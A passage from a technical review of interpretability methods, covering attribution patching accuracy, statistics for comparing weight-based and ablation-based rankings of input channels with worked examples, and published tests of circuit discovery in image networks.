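Attribution patching extends the same idea to a substitute from another input. For a component with activation $a$, let $\delta$ be the difference between the substitute and $a$, and $M$ the quantity to measure. The true effect and its estimate are

$$\Delta=M(a+\delta)-M(a),\qquad \hat\Delta=\nabla_aM\cdot\delta.$$

With $\delta=-a$, the estimate is the negative of activation times gradient. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all components at once.

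Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace the error in attribution patching to curvature, meaning that the gradient changes between $a$ and $a+\delta$. The leading term of the error is $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. They found that most of the error comes from the layers after the component. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting only for the component's own curvature produced errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction.

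Their reliability score compares this leading error with the estimate,

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|}.$$

A value far below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound, while a value near 1 suggests that even its sign may be wrong. Adding the term $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$ to the estimate takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. A version that splits the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

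The theory assumes that the network is smooth between the two activations, but a ReLU has a corner where its second derivative doesn't exist. The second derivative is 0 everywhere else, so if a patch takes a unit across the corner, $\tilde R$ can be 0 while the estimate is badly wrong. For example, when the windows are removed from the car photograph, the estimate is −5 and the curvature is 0, but the true change is −2. The score therefore gives little protection against such errors in image networks built from ReLUs.

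Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the gradient along the whole path. In the form that Arora and colleagues use, the score of a component with activation $v(x)$ on the input and $v(x')$ on the contrasting input is

$$\Delta v\int_0^1\frac{\partial m(v_\alpha)}{\partial v}\,d\alpha\ \approx\ \Delta v\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\partial m(v^{(i)})}{\partial v},$$

with $\Delta v=v(x)-v(x')$, $v_\alpha=v(x')+\alpha\,\Delta v$ and $v^{(i)}=v(x')+\tfrac in\Delta v$, where $m$ is the measured quantity. In the car example, raising the windows' contribution from 0 to 5 leaves the unit off until it reaches 3. The gradient is 0 for the first 60% of the path and 1 for the remaining 40%, and $5\times0.4=2$ is exactly the true effect. Ten steps also give 2, but three steps give 3.3.

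Each step requires one backward pass. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more. Even an exact integral gives only the effect of changing one component by itself, so, like single ablation, it does not detect the two inhibitors.

### How accurate the estimates are

The accuracy of attribution patching can vary greatly between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares it with real patching in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.972. In π0.5, the largest positive estimates were for changes of direction in the instruction, but the measured effect of those changes was negative. For other changes, the estimates were reasonable in early layers and increasingly too small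 in later ones.

Saturated attention is one known cause of underestimates in transformers. An attention weight of 0.001 grows large only after the score behind it has risen by about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, so the gradient at the starting point is almost useless for predicting the effect of a large change. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that existing work lists the adequacy of such first-order estimates as an open problem.

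Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's total error in GPT-2, and that the estimates for these components were off by similar amounts on different prompts. They therefore used exact patching on a small sample and adjusted the remaining estimates based on the results. On single prompts in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time on exact measurements of the largest estimated effects. For effects averaged over many prompts about facts, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error by 75% to 79%.

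Researchers commonly estimate every component's effect, then check the highest-ranked ones by intervening on them directly. This catches components that the estimate overrates, but misses those with an estimate near 0 and a large true effect. Zhang and colleagues draw some of the components they measure exactly from across the whole range of estimates, which gives some chance of finding the missed ones. They also warn that accurate effects for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit once many components are ablated together.

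RelP instead changes the backward pass. It replaces each non-linear operation with a linear one that gives the same output on the current input, then takes a single gradient. For a smooth activation function of the form $x\,\sigma(x)$, it treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant. Arora and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients in Llama 3.1 8B, on sentences where the verb must agree with its subject. RelP did better in almost all settings with one backward pass instead of ten, and about 200 neurons chosen by it gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. They also report that it had the best results of the attribution methods they ran on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public set of tests for circuit-finding methods. These tests score the chosen components as a set, so they show that RelP ranks the right components near the top, but not that its estimate for any one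 of them is accurate.

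## Comparing the two rankings, with a worked example

Weight scores and ablation each rank a unit's input channels by importance. Researchers can compare the full rankings, compare only the top channels, or build a circuit from each ranking and test how well it reproduces the unit's behavior. These comparisons can give very different impressions of the same data, as a small example shows.

A unit has six input channels with independent activations. As derived earlier, mean-ablating channel $i$ typically changes the unit's input by $|w_i|\sigma_i$, the size of the channel's weight times the standard deviation of its activation.

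| Channel | Weight | Standard deviation | Effect | Rank by weight | Rank by effect | Share of the input's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1 | 5 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 2 | 1 | 49% |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 3 | 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 4 | 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 5 | 6 | 0.4% |
| 6 | −0.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 6 | 4 | 4% |

Because the channels are independent, the variance of the unit's input is the sum of the squared effects, 0.99, and each channel has a definite share. Channel 1 has the largest weight but hardly varies. Channel 4 has less than half that weight but accounts for over a third of the variance.

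### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures whether the two scores put the whole list in the same order. With $n$ channels, no ties, and $d_i$ the difference between channel $i$'s two ranks, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The absolute rank differences are 4, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 2, and their squares sum to 26, so $\rho=1-156/210\approx0.26$. A common alternative, Kendall's correlation, compares the order of each pair of channels. The two rankings agree on 9 of the 15 pairs and disagree on 6, so Kendall's correlation is $(9-6)/15=0.20$.

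In a short list, the correlation between unrelated rankings is often far from 0 by chance. Of the 720 possible orders of six channels, 237 have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.26 with a given order, so a correlation this high occurs by chance about one time in three.

Rank correlation counts every position equally, which is its main problem in a long list. Suppose a unit has 200 channels, of which ten matter. If both rankings put those ten at the top in the same order and the other 190 in unrelated orders, the expected correlation is only 0.14. If the two rankings are instead identical except that the top ten have swapped places with the next ten, the correlation is 0.998, although the two top-ten lists have no channel in common.

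Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, used exact patching in GPT-2 small to check two gradient scores for edges, EAP (attribution patching) and EAP-IG (its version with integrated gradients). EAP had the higher Kendall correlation with the exact ranking over all edges. But EAP-IG often produced circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour better, and its top edges overlapped more with the exact ones when the lists had fewer than about 50 edges. The researchers call correlation over all edges a flawed measure because most edges are nearly irrelevant to a circuit.

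Ties also complicate the comparison. If a unit is off on every test image, or a channel never reaches it, the measured effect is exactly 0, so many channels can share that value. The usual rule gives tied channels the average of the ranks they occupy. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* warns that small estimation errors can break such ties and lower the correlation, even if the method orders the truly unequal values correctly.

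 The correlation is also undefined, as the same 2026 paper notes, when every channel in one of the lists has the same score.

A ranking can consist mostly of ties. *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) ranks individual weights by how much the network's accuracy changes when each one is set to zero. With 6,000 test images, accuracy can take only 6,001 values, but a network such as ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so most of them must tie, and their order within a tie is arbitrary. The paper also describes these accuracy changes as close to noise in large networks.

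### Overlap of the top channels

Comparing the top $k$ channels of each list shows whether both scores select the same circuit. In the example, the top three by weight are channels 1, 2 and 3, and the top three by effect are channels 2, 4 and 3. The lists share two of three channels, an overlap of 67%. Their Jaccard index is 2/4, or 50%, so a reader needs to know which measure a paper uses.

If the rankings are unrelated, two top-$k$ lists from $N$ channels share $k^2/N$ channels on average, or a fraction $k/N$ of each list. The probability of sharing exactly $s$ is

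$$P(s)=\frac{\binom{k}{s}\binom{N-k}{k-s}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which Hanna and colleagues use to test the overlap between circuits. With $N=6$ and $k=3$, the probabilities of sharing 0, 1, 2 or 3 channels are 1/20, 9/20, 9/20 and 1/20. Two unrelated rankings therefore share at least two of their top three half the time.

A much smaller overlap can be stronger evidence when the lists are longer. Two top-twenty lists from unrelated rankings of 200 channels share two channels on average, and they share five or more only about 3% of the time. An overlap of five channels, or 25%, would be good evidence that the rankings are related, but a circuit built from one list would still leave out three quarters of the channels in the other.

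Chen, Yin and colleagues found that the top tenth of weights by magnitude and the top tenth by effect on accuracy overlapped by at most about 25%, where chance gives 10%. For the other tenths, the chance level depends on how they calculated the overlap. Their formula counts the weights that enter the overlap each time both lists grow by a tenth, then divides by the size of a tenth. Both lists eventually contain every weight, so the ten values must average 1. The ten values they report for one small network average 0.13, so they must have used a different calculation. They probably reported the share of each tenth by magnitude that falls in the same tenth by effect on accuracy, for which chance gives 10% in every tenth.

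Overlap also counts every missing channel equally. In the example, the top three channels by weight include two of the top three by effect but miss channel 4, which has 36% of the variance. Other sets of three with the same 67% overlap retain very different shares of the variance. Channels 2, 4 and 6 retain 90%, while channels 3, 4 and 5 retain 46%.

The same thing happens in trained models. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the attention heads and MLPs in a known circuit for GPT-2's name-completion task. Its faithfulness was 0, while a circuit chosen the same way for a year-range completion task reached 51%. On a verb-agreement task, an EAP circuit with about 250 edges overlapped well with the circuit from exact patching but performed poorly. The researchers think it lacked one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP.

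They also tested circuits on tasks other than their own. Across all task pairs, faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 with component overlap, mostly because very low overlaps go with failure and very high ones with success. Moderate overlaps were less informative. For example, the circuits for naming a word's category and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit achieved a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit achieved only 0.2 on the category task.

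### How well the kept channels reproduce the response

The most direct comparison keeps the top channels from each ranking, replaces the rest with their averages and measures how closely the result follows the full unit. For independent channels, the correlation between the reduced input and the full input is the square root of the share of variance retained:

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\in K}w_i^2\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i}w_i^2\sigma_i^2}},$$

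where $K$ is the set of channels kept. Repeating the calculation for each size gives a curve. The table shows the variance retained, with the correlation in brackets.

| Channels kept | Largest weights | Largest effects | Random sets, average variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% (0.09) | 49% (0.70) | 17% |
| 2 | 50% (0.71) | 86% (0.93) | 33% |
| 3 | 59% (0.77) | 95% (0.97) | 50% |
| 4 | 96% (0.98) | 99% (0.99) | 67% |
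| 5 | 96% (0.98) | 99.6% (0.998) | 83% |
| 6 | 100% (1) | 100% (1) | 100% |

The weight ranking is worse than a random choice if only one channel is kept, slightly better than random at three, and nearly as good as the effect ranking at four. Agreement between the two rankings at one size is therefore weak evidence that they agree at other sizes. A correlation of 0.77 may also seem better than it is. If the activations are normally distributed and the bias turns the unit on for half of the inputs, the top three channels by weight predict the unit's on/off state correctly 78% of the time, compared with 93% for the top three by effect and 50% for guessing.

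In *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, Knittel and Pfister (2026) plot curves of this kind for the MLP neurons of language models. They rank the earlier neurons and attention outputs by their squared effects, calculated as in the example. Besides the correlation, they measure how well the reduced input separates cases where the neuron is active from cases where it is inactive. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen active case gets a higher value than a randomly chosen inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5. It suits a neuron that is off most of the time, because errors in the input don't matter if the neuron stays off.

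Hamblin and colleagues use the absolute value of the correlation for their image units. A circuit with a correlation of -1 with the full unit would therefore score as well as a perfect copy. This cannot happen in the example, where the correlation is never negative, but it can when channels are correlated.

In the example, no set of channels retains more variance than the same number of channels with the largest effects. This is not guaranteed when channels interact. On the word-category task, Hanna and colleagues found that a version of EAP-IG produced a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges, while circuits built from exact patching scores never did as well. They caution that the EAP-IG circuit may have left out important heads that work against the right answer. In a trained network, then, the ranking by single effects is a strong competitor to the weight ranking, but not necessarily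 the best possible ranking.

### When one channel dominates

Suppose channel 2's standard deviation is 5 instead of 1, and nothing else changes. Its effect rises from 0.70 to 3.50, and it now accounts for 96% of the variance. Neither ranking changes, so the rank correlation is still 0.26 and the top-three overlap is still 67%. But the top three channels by weight now retain 97% of the variance and have a correlation of 0.98 with the full input.

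This result is weak evidence for the weight ranking, because any set of three channels that includes channel 2 retains at least 96%. Half of all possible sets of three include channel 2, so a random choice does about as well half the time.

Among the five channels other than the dominant one, channel 2, the rank correlation between weight magnitude and effect is 0.10. Keeping the two of these with the largest weights, channels 1 and 3, retains 20% of the remaining variance, while keeping the two with the largest effects, channels 4 and 3, retains 90%. A researcher who needs only a good approximation of the unit can stop at channel 2, but the weights give little support for a claim to have found the other inputs as well.

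### Controls

The score of a random set is the natural baseline, and it can be surprisingly high. When Knittel and Pfister kept a random quarter of the inputs to neurons in the middle layers of their models, the set still scored about 0.7 to 0.86 on their measure of active and inactive cases.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The researcher draws many random circuits and checks whether the proposed circuit is more faithful than a chosen share of them, such as 90%. In the six-channel example, the top three channels by weight retain more variance than 14 of the 20 possible sets of three, or 70%, so they would fail at the 90% threshold. The result depends on how the researcher draws the random circuits, because it is easy to be more faithful than small or disconnected ones.

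A circuit can pass this test and still include channels that do nothing. Shi and colleagues check for these by adding a random path to the circuit and measuring the effect of removing one of the added edges. Removing an edge of the original circuit should have a larger effect. For two of the published circuits they examined, removing 20% of the edges made little difference. Channel 1 in the example also contributes little, since dropping it from the top three by weight lowers the retained variance only from 59.3% to 58.5%.

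The sets also need to be the same size. The top four channels by weight retain 96% of the variance and the top three by effect retain 95%, so allowing the weight ranking one more channel would favour it. In circuits with several layers, the number of kernels kept can also be misleading, because some may be dead ends, with no path back to the image or forward to the unit. Hamblin and colleagues therefore also measure circuit size without these kernels.

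Scoring and testing on the same inputs favours scores that use activations over weight scores, which use no inputs, because activation-based scores can fit chance features of the sample. Hamblin and colleagues appear to use the same 2,000 images for both steps, which could slightly exaggerate the advantage of gradient scores over weight size. Knittel and Pfister avoid this problem by estimating variances on one set of texts and testing on another.

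Measuring effects on too few inputs can also make a weight ranking look better than it is. Suppose channel 6 is inactive on 99% of images and has an activation of 20 on the rest, which gives it a standard deviation of about 2. In a sample of 50 images, there is a 61% chance that it never activates. If it doesn't, its measured effect is 0, and it ranks last by effect as well as by weight. If the other effects are measured correctly, the rank correlation rises from 0.26 to 0.60, but only because the sample missed the images on which channel 6 matters.

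Measured effects need error bars for the same reason. A standard deviation estimated from 50 images has an error of about 10% if activations are normally distributed, so the effects of channels 2 and 4 are roughly 0.70 ± 0.07 and 0.60 ± 0.06. They would come out in the wrong order about one time in seven. Swapping them would lower the rank correlation from 0.26 to 0.14 but would not change the top-three sets.

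Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, recommend the bootstrap to estimate this uncertainty. They resample the original dataset with replacement 100 times, repeat the whole search on each new dataset, and report how much the resulting circuits overlap. They found that even exactly measured effects vary a great deal between inputs of the same kind, and that selecting a circuit from the scores can amplify small changes. A circuit whose scores vary widely across single inputs is not necessarily bad. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* attributes many extremely poor scores on single inputs to how researchers define the score.

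Along with the bootstrap, it is useful to measure the effect ranking twice, on separate halves of the inputs, and compare the results. If the two versions correlate at only 0.6, a weight ranking that correlates with the effect ranking at 0.5 is doing well. Results should also show the spread across units. Hamblin and colleagues plot the median of 60 units per network, but note that some units keep their responses in very small circuits while others lose them quickly.

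### A checklist for published claims

A reader who meets the claim that weight size identifies the important channels can ask:

1. What did the researchers measure as the effect: the unit's response or the network's loss, with which ablation and on which inputs?
2. Does the agreement concern the whole list or the top $k$, and what would unrelated rankings score?
3. Did they run the selected channels as a circuit, and at more than one size?
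4. How well do random sets of the same size do?
5. Does the result survive without the single most important channel?
6. Did they choose the channels on one set of inputs and test them on another, with enough inputs to include rare activations?
7. How much does the effect ranking change on fresh inputs, and how much does the agreement vary from unit to unit?

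## Tests on single units in image networks

The best case for identifying a circuit from its largest weights comes from ten units in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues measured these responses in *Curve Detectors* (2020), and their companion article, *Curve Circuits* (2021), explains how the network builds the units from earlier ones.

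### Curve detectors and their hand-built copy

The main inputs to a curve detector are earlier curve units and line units. In the kernel from an earlier curve unit, the positive weights form a curve. Olah and colleagues interpret this as a search for tangents, in which the detector responds to a small piece of curve at a matching angle at each point along its own curve. The pattern rotates with the detector's orientation. If the earlier unit has a slightly different orientation, the weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that it matches better. These regularities across the family of units would be hard to explain if the large weights had little to do with what the units detect.

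Cammarata and colleagues compared hand-built copies of the curve detectors with the originals on drawn curves. The copies responded approximately as the originals did over a range of radii and orientations, so the algorithm is enough to detect curves. But drawn curves are an easy test, because the researchers designed the artificial weights for curves, and the originals also respond to things other than curves.

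One of the ten, unit 379, fires in 11% of cases on ImageNet photographs, usually weakly. Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves of an opposing orientation. The researchers estimate that curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's total activation. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. Labelling errors clearly explain some of it, because many images that made the unit fire but had no obvious curve turned out to contain a subtle one. The researchers found these curves by visualising each channel's contribution rather than the weights alone.

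The small weights that Olah and colleagues do not understand could still produce part of the remaining 45%, and a comparison on drawn curves would not detect this. Unit 379 averages about −200 before the ReLU, so small contributions rarely matter on a typical image. They matter most when the unit is close to its threshold, which is common among the images that activate it because most of its firing is weak.

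The list of curve detectors was also incomplete. *Curve Detectors* reports gaps in the range of orientations that the mixed3b units cover. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found more curve detectors with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at a time. Some of these detectors fill the earlier gaps, and none is apparent from single units. A ranking of a later unit's input channels would not reveal them, just as it would not reveal the car feature that InceptionV1 spreads over dog units.

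### Weight size against gradient scores

Hamblin and colleagues tested weight size directly against other scores. They used AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18, all trained on ImageNet, and a second AlexNet made by training the first for another 50 epochs with a penalty that pushes whole kernels and filters towards zero. The extra training lowered its accuracy from 56.55% to 53.03%. Every kernel in the retrained network's first layer had an average absolute weight above 0.001, but in the next four layers only 82%, 54%, 63% and 58% did.

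For each network, they picked 60 filters at random, spread evenly over the convolutional layers from the third to the last. They started at the third layer so that every circuit would span several layers. They followed the procedure described earlier, keeping the highest-scoring kernels at 13 levels and correlating each circuit's activations with the original activations over 2,000 ImageNet images (two per category).

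The researchers scored each kernel with three gradient-based methods, ActGrad, SNIP and FORCE, and by its average absolute weight. They also removed kernels at random as another baseline.

Circuits from all three gradient scores reproduced the filters better than circuits from weight size, even in the AlexNet with the penalty. The penalty should have favoured weight size, because it had already shrunk the kernels that the network could do without. The three gradient scores performed about equally well, with ActGrad slightly ahead in places. Hamblin and colleagues plot the median correlations as curves and give no table of values, so the result shows which scores are better but not by how much. Their text does not discuss whether weight size beat random selection.

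They then applied ActGrad to all 896 filters in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers. In the network with the penalty, half of the kernels were enough to keep every filter's correlation with its original response above 0.99. With a fifth or fewer, the filters differed increasingly in how well they preserved their responses, and some did so with only 0.1% of the kernels.

The 13-kernel circuit mentioned earlier approximates conv3:56, filter 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer. Its strongest connections show that the filter mainly detects a magenta dot in the middle right of the patch it covers, although the filter's feature visualisation in the full network suggests something much more complicated. The example shows that a very small circuit can exist, but it is not evidence that choosing the largest weights would find it, because ActGrad selected these kernels.

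### Deep circuits and direct inputs

It is easiest to see in the earlier layers why weight size predicts importance poorly in this test. A kernel between the first and second layers helps compute one second-layer channel, which feeds hundreds of units in the third layer. The kernel's weights are the same whichever of those units a researcher studies, so sorting by weight size ranks the earlier kernels in the same order for every third-layer unit. Only the kernels that feed a unit directly have scores specific to that unit.

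*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* measured how much circuitry different image categories share and found overlaps from under 1% to over 99%. A ranking by raw weight would select nearly the same early kernels for every category, so it can't be right for both categories in a pair that shares under 1%.

Most of the kernels in Hamblin and colleagues' test are shared in this way. Of the 12,864 kernels upstream of conv3:56, at most a few hundred feed it directly. The test is therefore good evidence that weight magnitude is a poor guide to circuits several layers deep, but much weaker evidence about how well weight magnitude ranks a unit's own input channels.

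The test also puts weight size at a disadvantage by ranking kernels from different layers together. The weight score is the plain average of absolute weights, and the paper describes no adjustment for differences in typical weight size between layers. Suppose, for example, that a unit has 10 direct kernels, all with scores below 0.05, and the layer before has 100 kernels, all with scores above 0.1. A circuit with a tenth of the 110 kernels has 11, and ranking by raw weight takes all of them from the earlier layer. No signal reaches the unit, so the circuit fails even if weight size ranks the direct kernels perfectly. A random choice of 11 would include at least one direct kernel about two times in three.

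Averaging over the kernel adds a further bias because it doesn't account for the number of weights in the kernel. AlexNet's first-layer kernels are 11 by 11, while most of its later ones are 3 by 3.

Hamblin and colleagues tested an adjustment for layers, but they report it only for ActGrad. They rescaled the scores within each layer to run from 0 to 1 before combining them. For 20 random filters with a tenth of the kernels kept, the unadjusted circuits contained almost all of the first layer's kernels, while the adjusted ones contained 35% to 60% of them. The adjustment helped some filters and harmed others. If weight size responds in the same way, the adjustment would not fix it. However, the imbalance between layers may be worse for weight size because, unlike ActGrad, it does not reflect how strongly an early kernel's signal reaches the unit.

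The smallest circuits are also hard to compare, because pruning can break every path from the image to the unit, and Hamblin and colleagues then give the circuit a correlation of 0. In the AlexNet with the penalty, this happened to 6% of ActGrad circuits with 1% of the kernels kept, 30% with 0.5% and 81% with 0.1%. When more than half of the circuits have a correlation of 0, the median is also 0, so at the smallest size the comparison can hardly distinguish a good kernel score from a bad one. The paper does not report these rates for weight size. Pruning by weight size probably breaks paths sooner, because it scores each kernel without regard to the others on its path.

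A cleaner test of the input channels would leave the earlier layers intact and remove only kernels that feed the unit directly. Researchers could rank these kernels by weight magnitude, by ActGrad and at random, then compare circuits of equal size. Each image would need only one run. ActGrad would probably still do better, since it includes the activations, but the gap could be much smaller than in deep circuits. For deep circuits, path-magnitude would be a fairer weight-only score, because it would rank early kernels differently for different units.

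### Circuits found by attribution

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, compared weight size with a method they call cross-layer attribution. For unit $m$ in one layer and unit $n$ in the next, the score is

$$\text{attr}(m,n)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[|a_m|\,\frac{\partial\|A_n\|_2}{\partial a_m}\right],$$

where $a_m$ is the activation of unit $m$ on image $x$ and $\|A_n\|_2$ is the L2 norm of unit $n$'s activation map. The method keeps a fixed number of units per layer. It starts with those that have the highest total scores, then goes back and forth through the layers, each time choosing again the units with the strongest links to the units already chosen in neighbouring layers. It stops when the selection no longer changes. The gradient keeps its sign, so inhibitory units get negative scores and tend to drop out, whereas a ranking by absolute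 weight would include them.

The researchers first applied the method to the car detector in InceptionV1, using 100 photographs of cars and selecting five units per layer. Olah and colleagues had identified three units in the previous layer that detect wheels, windows and car bodies. According to Rajaram and colleagues, these three have the largest weights to the car detector of all the units in that layer. Attribution selected all three among its five. The layer has 512 channels, so a random choice of five would include all three about once in two million attempts. For this unit, weight size and attribution therefore agree closely on the top-ranked channels. The evidence is limited, since the car detector became a textbook example because its large weights were easy to interpret.

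For a larger comparison, Rajaram and colleagues made a dataset in which each image combines photographs from two ImageNet categories, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, and the correct label is the pair. They retrained InceptionV1 on 20 such pairs, drawn from 10 categories, and looked for each category's circuit in the network's last three layers. They selected units in four ways: by attribution, by largest activation, by largest weight and at random.

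To test a circuit, the researchers set the units in its first layer to zero and recomputed the next layer. In this second layer, they then restored the original activations of every unit outside the circuit, so that the effect could spread only through the circuit's units. If the circuit detects tabby cats, the network should start to fail on pairs that include a tabby cat and still succeed on the others.

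Removing the circuits chosen by weight size had a negligible effect, as did removing random ones. Removing the most active units lowered accuracy significantly, and removing the attribution circuits lowered it much more. A separate test on the original InceptionV1 replaced the activations along the car circuit's paths with activations from a photograph of a banana. The attribution circuit again had a larger effect on the output than the circuits chosen by weight size.

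Weight size looks like a worse predictor in these results than in Hamblin and colleagues' result, but they depend on how the researchers used the weights. Their description of the larger comparison mentions no target unit for the weight ranking. Without a target, the ranking would pick the same units for tabby cats as for pyjamas, so those units could hardly be the circuit for either. Olah and colleagues instead started from a car detector and ranked its inputs.

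Restoring the other units could also hide an effect. Suppose the weight ranking includes a tabby unit in the first layer, but none of the units it feeds in the next. Setting the tabby unit to zero changes those units, but the test then restores them, so the output hardly changes. The experiment shows that weight size fails to find a concept's circuit in a network, but it provides little evidence about how well weight size ranks one unit's channels.

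CLIP, which matches images with text, can make mistakes when an image contains misleading writing, such as "green traffic light" written on a picture of a red traffic light. Rajaram and colleagues used attribution on 50 images to find the circuit in CLIP that detects this writing, and then removed it. On new images with misleading text, removing 6% of the edges in one layer raised accuracy from 3% to 87%. They did not compare this circuit with one chosen by weight size.

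### Later work on Hamblin's method

More recent vision studies generally start from attribution or ablation and do not test weight size again. Andrade (2025) extends Hamblin and colleagues' method to the units in AlexNet that represent whole categories. The method scores each connection by its estimated contribution to the category unit's activation and removes the weakest connections until accuracy falls to a set threshold. It then tests the circuit on new images, so the kernels are not chosen and tested on the same sample. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, describes two ways to connect features in neighbouring layers but does not compare the rankings the two methods produce. One multiplies the features by the weights between the layers, and the other ablates a feature and looks for the largest change in the next layer. There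 appears to be no published replication of Hamblin and colleagues' comparison between weight size and gradient scores.

Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, tested how stable the gradient rankings are. They used Hamblin and colleagues' procedure with SNIP scores, mainly on AlexNet, and retrained the network to change the ranking. One term of the training objective lowered the rank of the kernels that originally scored highest for a unit, while other terms preserved the unit's feature visualisation and the network's outputs. They did this separately for ten units in each of the last three convolutional layers.

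After retraining, the ranks of kernels in earlier layers correlated only weakly with the original ranks, but the network was about as accurate as before. Circuits chosen by the new scores reproduced the original units about as well as the old circuits had, especially when more than half of the kernels were kept. The same unit can therefore have quite different top kernels in two networks that behave almost identically. Ordinary training has no term that makes rankings differ, so the experiment shows only that this can happen. The researchers had less success when they tried to change several circuits at once.

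The ranks of the kernels that feed the unit directly changed much less. This does not show that they are more stable, because the term that lowered the ranks applied only to kernels in earlier layers. Rescaling the channels of a ReLU network can put a unit's input channels in any order by weight, as described earlier, but it does not change SNIP scores, because each weight's gradient changes by the inverse factor.

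## Tests on the accuracy of whole image networks

Hamblin and colleagues measured how well a circuit reproduces one unit. Many more researchers have removed weights or units from an image classifier and measured how often it still gives the right label. Weight size can predict one of these outcomes but not the other. A channel may strongly affect the unit it feeds but hardly change accuracy, because the unit matters for only a few images or because other units carry the same information. Accuracy also changes only when the network's answer for some image switches between right and wrong, so removing a weight can lower the network's confidence on every image without changing accuracy.

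### One weight at a time

Chen, Yin and colleagues trained three classifiers, LeNet-5 (a small early network), ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small photographs in 10 classes, and Mini-ImageNet, which has 60,000 photographs in 100 classes. They then ranked the networks' individual weights by absolute value and divided them into ten equal groups. They call each weight a "weight-level neuron", so their "high-weight neurons" are single numbers inside a kernel.

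Those overlap figures, at most about 25% for the heaviest tenth, come from the first of three experiments, in which they set one weight at a time to zero. Comparing only the heaviest 1% to 2% of weights did not improve the agreement on CIFAR-10, though it did on Mini-ImageNet. The best agreement came from a LeNet trained on price charts of futures contracts, where the overlap for the heaviest tenth was 42%.

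The low overlap may be largely noise, because most weights in a large network tie in their measured effect on accuracy, as noted earlier. Suppose the heaviest tenth of a network's weights really are the most important tenth, but only one in six of them has a measurable effect on the test images, and every other weight ties at zero. If the remaining places in the top tenth by effect are filled at random from the tied weights, the measured overlap is about 24%, even though the true overlap is 100%. Chen and colleagues say that the overlap analysis is most reliable for small networks such as LeNet and noisier for ResNets. Their main overlap curves are labelled by dataset, not by network, so a reader can't tell how much of this noise each curve contains.

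Removing a whole filter changes far more than removing one weight, and the resulting ranking is much steadier. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) measured the effects of removal once on training images and once on test images, and the two sets had a correlation of 95.67%.

The overlap formula used by Chen and colleagues can also exceed 1, although they state that it cannot. If the two scores rank two weights in opposite orders and each interval contains one weight, the top-one lists share nothing and the top-two lists share both weights, so the overlap for the second interval is (2 − 0)/1 = 2.

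If the reported values are instead the share of each tenth that matches in both rankings, as suggested earlier, the futures result needs a different reading. Overlap there was 3% to 9% for the tenths in the lower-middle of the ranking and rose to 10% for the lightest tenth. The researchers take the rise as evidence that importance does not fall steadily with weight. But a weight in the bottom tenth of both rankings is small and unimportant, as expected if weight predicts importance.

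### A tenth of the weights at a time

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues changed a whole tenth of the weights at once, by adding or subtracting a constant or by multiplying or dividing by one. They fixed the size of the change at the smallest value that visibly hurt accuracy when applied to the heaviest tenth, then used the same value for the other nine. As a baseline, they did the same to a randomly chosen tenth ten times and averaged the results. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by these amounts, which they give as percentage points:

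| Change to the weights | Heaviest tenth | Second tenth | Lightest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | 45.18 | 14.70 | 1.27 | 6.33 |
| Subtract a constant | 38.39 | 17.01 | 1.43 | 7.41 |
| Multiply | 74.38 | 5.10 | 1.80 | 5.08 |
| Divide | 79.33 | 3.89 | 1.51 | 3.33 |

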